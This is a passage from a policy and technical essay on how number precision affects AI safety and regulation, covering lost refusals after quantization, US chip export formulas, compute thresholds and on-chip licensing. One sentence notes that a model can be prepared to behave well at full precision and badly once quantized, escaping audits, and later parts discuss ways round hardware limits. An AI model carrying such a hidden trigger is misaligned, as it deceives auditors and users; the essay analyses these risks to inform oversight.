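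Developers can also repair a model's safety after rounding its weights. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes a method that trains the model further on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and changes only the weights most important for safety. The method stores these changes in the same low-precision format as the rest of the model. This avoids the problem with ordinary unlearning, where the developer makes small adjustments and then erases them by rounding.

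DeepSeek's V4 models use their 4-bit expert weights during reinforcement learning, so they produce any safe behaviour they learn at that stage with those 4-bit weights. The test scores given earlier for NVIDIA's compressed Nemotron 3 Ultra measure capability, and Kadadekar's experiments show why such scores can't replace a safety test.

Quicker checks can miss the problem. When Kaya added only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Kadadekar had more success measuring how much the opening words of a model's refusals had changed. This measure flagged all ten versions with a dangerous or nearly dangerous loss of refusals and rated 23 of the 45 rounded versions as low risk. But Kadadekar had tuned it on those same versions, so it may work less well on others.

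*OpenUnlearning* (2025) recommends testing unlearned models with methods such as quantization in the final audit before release, not during routine development. Khan and Sohel want a 4-bit model's score on the forgotten material to become a standard measure, because a regulator might otherwise approve a 16-bit model while the company runs a 4-bit one. Someone can also deliberately prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, which auditors would miss if they tested only the full-precision model.

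Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise comparing each 4-bit version with its original. A developer can compare the versions it releases, but third parties make many of the 4-bit copies that people run on laptops and phones, often with a single command. A developer that publishes its weights can't test all of those copies, so the people who make or deploy them would have to test them.

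## Whether a limit on precision can be defined and enforced

Anyone can round a published model's weights with a single command, so a government could hardly enforce a rule about the precision of models. A rule about chips is more practical, because few companies make the fastest ones. US export rules already consider bit length, and chip makers have limited precision on some of their products for commercial reasons. Both practices show how a limit on precision might work and how people might get around it, though neither is meant to make AI safer.

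### How US export rules count bits

US export rules measure an AI chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, summed across all its processing units. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which counts as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. The strictest category of controls starts at 4,800. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value any of them gives.

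The relative speeds in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* show how this works for two of NVIDIA's Blackwell products. The table sets each product's 16-bit speed to 1.

| Bits | GB200 speed | GB200 speed × bits | GB300 speed | GB300 speed × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 24 |

The GB200 has the same TPP at every precision. The GB300's 4-bit circuits run at six times its 16-bit speed, compared with four times in the GB200, which raises its TPP by half. Under a given TPP limit, a chip with the GB300's ratio could therefore have only two thirds of the 16-bit speed of a chip with the GB200's ratio. A manufacturer could avoid this reduction by slowing the 4-bit circuits to four times the 16-bit speed.

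A limit on TPP therefore caps the product of speed and bits, and leaves the choice of precision to the manufacturer. Kumar and colleagues similarly treated the compute used by an operation as proportional to its bits. But equal TPP isn't equally useful to developers at every precision. By the earlier estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters, 4-bit training at four times the 16-bit speed takes about 52% as long as 16-bit training, including the extra training needed to reach the same loss. A chip just under the limit can do nearly twice as much useful training in 4 bits as in 16. As developers learn to use fewer bits, a fixed TPP limit allows more capable models.

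The definition of bit length also leaves some awkward cases. It takes the longer of the two inputs to a multiplication, so a chip that multiplies ternary weights by 8-bit activations counts as an 8-bit chip. If a future chip could multiply FP4 by FP8 as fast as FP4 by FP4, its TPP would double. The definition doesn't mention the shared scales in block formats. Counting them would make NVFP4 a 4.5-bit format and raise the GB300's figure in the table from 24 to 27. The rule covers processors that compute inside their memory, but analog ones store their weights as noisy conductances, which have no bit length, so a regulator would have to decide how many bits to count for them.

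An older rule shows why the choice of precision matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced a measure that included operations on short numbers. Cheap consumer processors had gained multimedia circuits for such operations, so the old measure overstated their ability to do scientific computing by up to a factor of two. The new measure counted only 64-bit arithmetic and multiplied the speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which supercomputers used, and by 0.3 for other processors. Computers above 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second needed a licence.

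That was a sensible way to find machines for scientific simulation, but it would work poorly for AI chips. In Świrydowicz and colleagues' tests, the GB300, one of the fastest AI chips in the world, performed 1.1 trillion 64-bit operations per second with its built-in circuits. With the 0.3 weighting, it would score 0.33, less than half the 2006 limit.

### Small chips, memory and remote access

A limit on each chip encourages buyers to combine many smaller ones. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes how the US government tried to prevent this by adding a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. In the 2025 text, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92, meaning its area is about 270 square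 millimetres or less. Without this test, three such chips could match one with a TPP of 4,800 while avoiding the strictest controls. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

The rules changed twice in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast it can read and write its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of the chips to confirm their performance.

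In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent out computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that with about 750 NVIDIA H100 or H200 chips. National Law Review lists changes to who needs a licence and how chip factories must check their customers, but no change to the TPP formula.

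### Laws that count operations

Laws about AI models usually set thresholds by the number of operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule would also have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for controlling exports of unpublished model weights (Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips*, 2025). The government never enforced that rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

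Neither the EU's threshold nor California's adjusts for bit width. The usual estimate of training operations is 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would slightly exceed the EU's threshold whether its developer used 16 bits or 4.

Developers can reach the threshold faster at lower precision. NVIDIA's B200 can perform up to 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4, judging by its 8-bit speed and the GB200's ratios between precisions. At those peak speeds, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 51 days at 16 bits and 13 days at 4. Real training is slower, and some layers stay in 16 bits, but lower precision could still bring a developer with fewer chips under the law.

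A fixed operation count slightly overstates the capability of a 4-bit model, which for a safety law is an error on the side of caution. If 4-bit training needs 43% more operations to reach the same loss, as estimated earlier, a 4-bit model trained with 10²⁵ operations performs like a 16-bit model trained with about 7 × 10²⁴.

Weighting the count by bits, as TPP does, would cause a larger error in the opposite direction. Each 4-bit operation would count as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so a developer could perform 4 × 10²⁵ of them before reaching the threshold. The resulting model would perform like one trained with about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits, nearly three times the limit. The error would be greater for the largest models, which seem to lose less from 4-bit training. A rule about how capable a model might be would therefore work better without this weighting, although it suits rules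 about how much work a chip can do.

Compute thresholds also depend on what counts as an "operation". The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so on a literal reading it would exclude a model trained with 4-bit integers. Chen and colleagues found that these integers worked about as well as FP4 in small blocks. California's wording covers both integer and floating-point operations. Emulation could also inflate a count, because one 16-bit multiplication may take nine 4-bit multiplications to emulate. These gaps matter less than they might in the EU, because the European Commission can revise its threshold and can classify a model below it as a systemic risk.

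### What a storage cap would allow

Trazzi and Yampolskiy considered it unsafe to give an AGI more than 10 gigabytes of storage. A storage cap limits the number of parameters only if the bits per parameter stay fixed.

| Bits per parameter | Parameters in 10 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 billion |
| 8 | 10 billion |
| 4.5 (NVFP4) | 17.8 billion |
| 4 | 20 billion |
| 2.5 | 32 billion |
| 1.58 (ternary) | about 51 billion |

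The cap that Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed in 2018 would have ruled out a 16-bit model with 27 billion parameters, which needs 54 gigabytes. Kim's 2.5-bit version of such a model fits under the cap and performs about as well on long programming tasks. Keeping the number of parameters down would therefore also require a rule against low precision, which is the opposite of limiting precision to hold AI back.

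The cap's unit is also uncertain. Trazzi and Yampolskiy write "Gb", which normally means gigabits, both for Turing's billion bits and for the size of Wikipedia, which is measured in gigabytes. If they meant gigabits, the cap would allow 0.6 billion parameters at 16 bits each or 2.5 billion at 4 bits each.

Neither figure could serve as a cap for all computers, because ordinary phones hold far more than 10 gigabytes of photos and videos. The cap would have to apply only to machines that run AI, and to every drive they can reach. Li's laptop kept most of its model on the solid-state drive, so a limit on main memory alone would not have stopped it.

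### Limits that chip makers have built in

NVIDIA has long restricted 64-bit arithmetic on its gaming cards. Its GTX Titan and GTX 780 Ti, both from 2013, used the same chip design, but the Titan ran 64-bit arithmetic at a third of its 32-bit speed and the 780 Ti at one twenty-fourth. On recent gaming cards the ratio is one sixty-fourth. The restriction gives scientists a reason to buy more expensive products and barely affects gamers, because games rarely need 64-bit arithmetic.

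The restriction shows that a manufacturer can limit one kind of arithmetic without most customers noticing. It works because it applies to a circuit, whatever program is running. But it does nothing to slow AI, which also rarely needs 64-bit arithmetic, and scientists can partly get around it with emulation.

NVIDIA has also imposed a limit that is more relevant to AI. The matrix circuits of the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can perform about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second if they add up the products in 16 bits, but only about 165 trillion if they add them up in 32 bits. This sort of limit could hinder AI most, because training is much more sensitive to the precision of the sums than to the precision of the numbers being multiplied.

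Even so, software can partly compensate for limited precision in hardware. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model, it found that the 8-bit matrix circuits on its NVIDIA chips kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up products. Its engineers moved the partial sums to the chips' general 32-bit circuits after every 128 products, which gave them accurate totals while most of the work stayed in 8 bits. A regulator could prevent this workaround only by also restricting the general circuits, which graphics and scientific programs depend on.

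NVIDIA's attempt to restrict one use of its chips was less successful. In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA released the RTX 3060 with a limiter designed to detect Ethereum mining and halve its speed. Within weeks, the company accidentally published a driver without the limiter. In 2022, NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, offered software that restored full mining speed on most of the affected cards.

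Ethereum mining should have been easy to limit, because all miners ran the same algorithm. AI programs vary far more and change every few months, so a limiter for AI would miss some of them and slow other work by mistake. As with mining, once one person finds a way around a software limit, everyone else only has to download the workaround.

### Which limit would single out AI

A ban on high-precision arithmetic would be a poor way to limit AI, because it would hurt almost every other use of computers more. AI needs unusually few bits, while simulations often need 64, graphics commonly uses 32, and even a spreadsheet would be useless with 4-bit numbers.

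A ban on fast low-precision circuits would single out AI much better. Few other programs multiply 4-bit numbers, and ordinary users wouldn't miss the circuits. Developers would have to go back to 16-bit multiplication, which by the earlier estimates would roughly double the time training spends on multiplication. But the ban would also slow down emulation for scientists, because it would remove the FP8 circuits that make emulation so fast on the GB300.

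The ban would also have little effect on people who only run models. They could still save memory by storing weights in 4 bits and converting them to 16 bits just before multiplying.

Memory bandwidth may be a better target for that use, because a chip has to read a model's active weights again for each new token. The January 2026 rule already includes a bandwidth limit, but lower precision weakens it, just as it weakens a storage cap. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes in 16 bits, so a chip with a bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second can read it about 46 times per second. In NVFP4 the same model takes up just under 40 gigabytes, and the chip can read it about 165 times per second. Serving many users together also weakens the limit, because the chip can use each weight several times after reading it once. A strict bandwidth limit would also affect many simulations, which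 spend much of their time moving data.

The November 2026 rule identifies harmless computing by its use, not by any property of the chip. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, but according to National Law Review, anyone relying on the exemption must file with the government. This approach avoids slowing permitted work by mistake, but it depends on honest filings and on inspectors who can check them.

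### Guarantees built into chips

Some researchers want AI chips themselves to enforce rules. In 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed giving AI chips a secure processor that holds a digital licence. The chip would stop or slow down if the licence expired or was invalid. Researchers at RAND, another US research institute, described chips that could communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of others, so that nobody could combine them into a large cluster.

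A licence of this kind could limit precision. Each instruction to a chip specifies a number format, so the secure processor could allow 4-bit multiplication for everyone and unlock 16-bit multiplication for approved users. But a 4-bit instruction is the same whether it comes from an ordinary 4-bit model or from a program emulating 16-bit arithmetic. To tell them apart, the chip would have to classify programs by their likely purpose, as the mining limiter did.

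A licence that limited the total amount of work would be harder to evade. Suppose the chip counted each multiplication in proportion to its bits, as TPP does. One 16-bit multiplication would use 16 units, while emulating it with nine 4-bit multiplications would use 36, so emulation would exhaust the licence more than twice as fast. Such a licence would limit total computing, and precision would affect only how the work is counted.

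Under such a licensing scheme, scientists and businesses would need extra hardware and regular licence renewals, and they would risk losing access in the middle of a project. Customers abroad might also distrust chips that a foreign government could switch off, and buy from another supplier instead. Deliberately unreliable chips would be poorly suited to the scheme, because checking a licence's digital signature takes exact calculations on numbers hundreds of bits long, and one wrong bit can make a valid licence look invalid.

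A chip's owner is also well placed to attack it. People have broken into other secure devices by briefly disturbing their power supply so that a security check goes wrong, and a government with a good laboratory could try the same on an AI chip. The independent laboratories in the January 2026 rule can measure how fast a sample of chips runs, but this can't establish that nobody will later reactivate a disabled circuit. Permanently removing the circuit would be safer, but it would also prevent approved users from unlocking it.

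Built-in guarantees would not cover chips already in use unless the manufacturer could add the guarantees through an update. An ordinary law can cover some of those chips. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre may need permission to keep using chips it already owns if it starts renting them to restricted companies. But enforcement depends on the data centre's records and the government's willingness to punish violations, and the rule applies to chips at any precision.
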